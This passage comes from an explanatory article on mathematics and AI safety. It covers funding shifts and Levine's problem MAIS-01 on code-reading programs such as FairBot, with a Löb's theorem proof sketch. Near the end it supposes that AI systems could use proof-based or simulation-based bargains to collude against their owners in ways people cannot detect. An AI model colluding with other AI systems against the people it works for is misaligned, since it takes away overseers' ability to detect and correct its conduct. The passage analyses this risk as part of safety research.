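British support has shifted towards nearer-term problems. Dalrymple (2023) proposed that scientific models of the world, together with mathematical proofs, might guarantee that powerful AI does what people intend. ARIA folded that area into a broader one in August 2026. Its main programme in the field now builds tools that AI agents can use to write software and prove it correct, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Such tools would help defend against hackers, and perhaps against an AI that tries to break into computer systems, but they don't reveal the AI's goals.

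Mathematicians can also try AI safety without leaving their jobs. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute held a six-week programme in late 2025, described in its *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*. A professor can run a reading course, or put the local AI safety group in touch with the mathematics department. Daniel Murfet went further and left the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, a safety organisation. He still mentors, now supervising newcomers through MATS, according to its *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*.

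The AI companies are also paying mathematicians to adapt to AI. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each committed $5 million to a $15 million programme run by the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). The programme will support workshops where mathematicians evaluate AI's results, learn the tools and agree on standards. The companies' combined $10 million equals everything Tsimerman's institute has raised so far, but none of the companies' money is for safety research.

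### Two programs that read each other's code

The first problem in Levine's collection, MAIS-01, comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People who play once and can't read each other's minds have good reason to defect. Levine considers what happens if the players are computer programs that can read each other's code before they choose.

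One simple program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Nobody can exploit it, but an extra space in the opponent's code is enough to make it defect. A more sensible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can find a formal proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it.

| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of itself | cooperates | cooperates |
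| The same program with different spacing | defects | cooperates |
| A program that always cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| A program that always defects | defects | defects |

Two FairBots cooperate, which is surprising because each is waiting for a proof about the other, and it looks as if they could wait forever. Christiano, Yudkowsky and four others showed that they cooperate using Löb's theorem, which says that if one can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", one can prove X itself. Here X is "both programs cooperate". If X has a proof, each FairBot will eventually find it and cooperate, so the condition holds.

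The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, then both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose S has a proof. A computer can check that proof, and a record of the check is itself a proof that S has a proof.
2. Put the two together. We have a proof that *if* S has a proof, both programs cooperate, and a proof that S does have one. That gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
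3. Each FairBot finds this proof, so both cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what S says, so we have just proved S.
5. S therefore has a proof, and by steps 1 to 3 both programs cooperate.

An opponent that defects can't fool FairBot, because no proof of its cooperation exists (unless the axioms of arithmetic prove false things about programs).

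A real program can't search forever. Critch worked out a version that looks only at proofs up to a fixed length, and showed that two copies cooperate once the limit is long enough. Levine wants to know how long the limit must be. If the proof of "if X has a proof, then X is true" takes *n* symbols, how many symbols might the shortest proof of X need? If the answer is about *n*², a 1,000-symbol proof of the first statement means X has a proof of at most about a million symbols, which a computer can check in a moment. If it is 2ⁿ, the proof of X could have more symbols than there are atoms in the universe, and the programs would never cooperate in practice. Levine suggests that a beginner take a simple proof system and two particular programs, and tabulate the shortest limit at which they cooperate.

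Long proofs are much easier to check than to find, but AI has made finding them easier too. Levine reports that an automated system already writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs and checks them in Lean. A simpler approach is to run the opponent's code and copy what it does. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever, so each cooperates some small fraction of the time, say 5%, without running the other's code. The chain of simulations then ends after about twenty steps on average, and both cooperate. The drawback is that, one time in twenty, a program using this approach cooperates with an opponent that always defects.

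AI systems that can read each other's code could use either method to make agreements that people can't. These agreements might prevent wars between the systems, but the systems could also agree to work against their owners. Levine points out that people might be unable to match or detect such cooperation. People can't hand over their own source code, so FairBot doesn't protect them when they deal with an AI. A very large answer to MAIS-01 might be better for people because it would prevent one form of collusion, though AI systems could still collude through simulation.

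Today's AI agents are also neural networks, and it is very hard to prove anything about their behaviour, so it isn't clear that the theorem describes any system a company will build. An AI may well solve MAIS-01 before the institute's visitors arrive in January. Someone would still have to work out whether real AI agents can make this kind of bargain.
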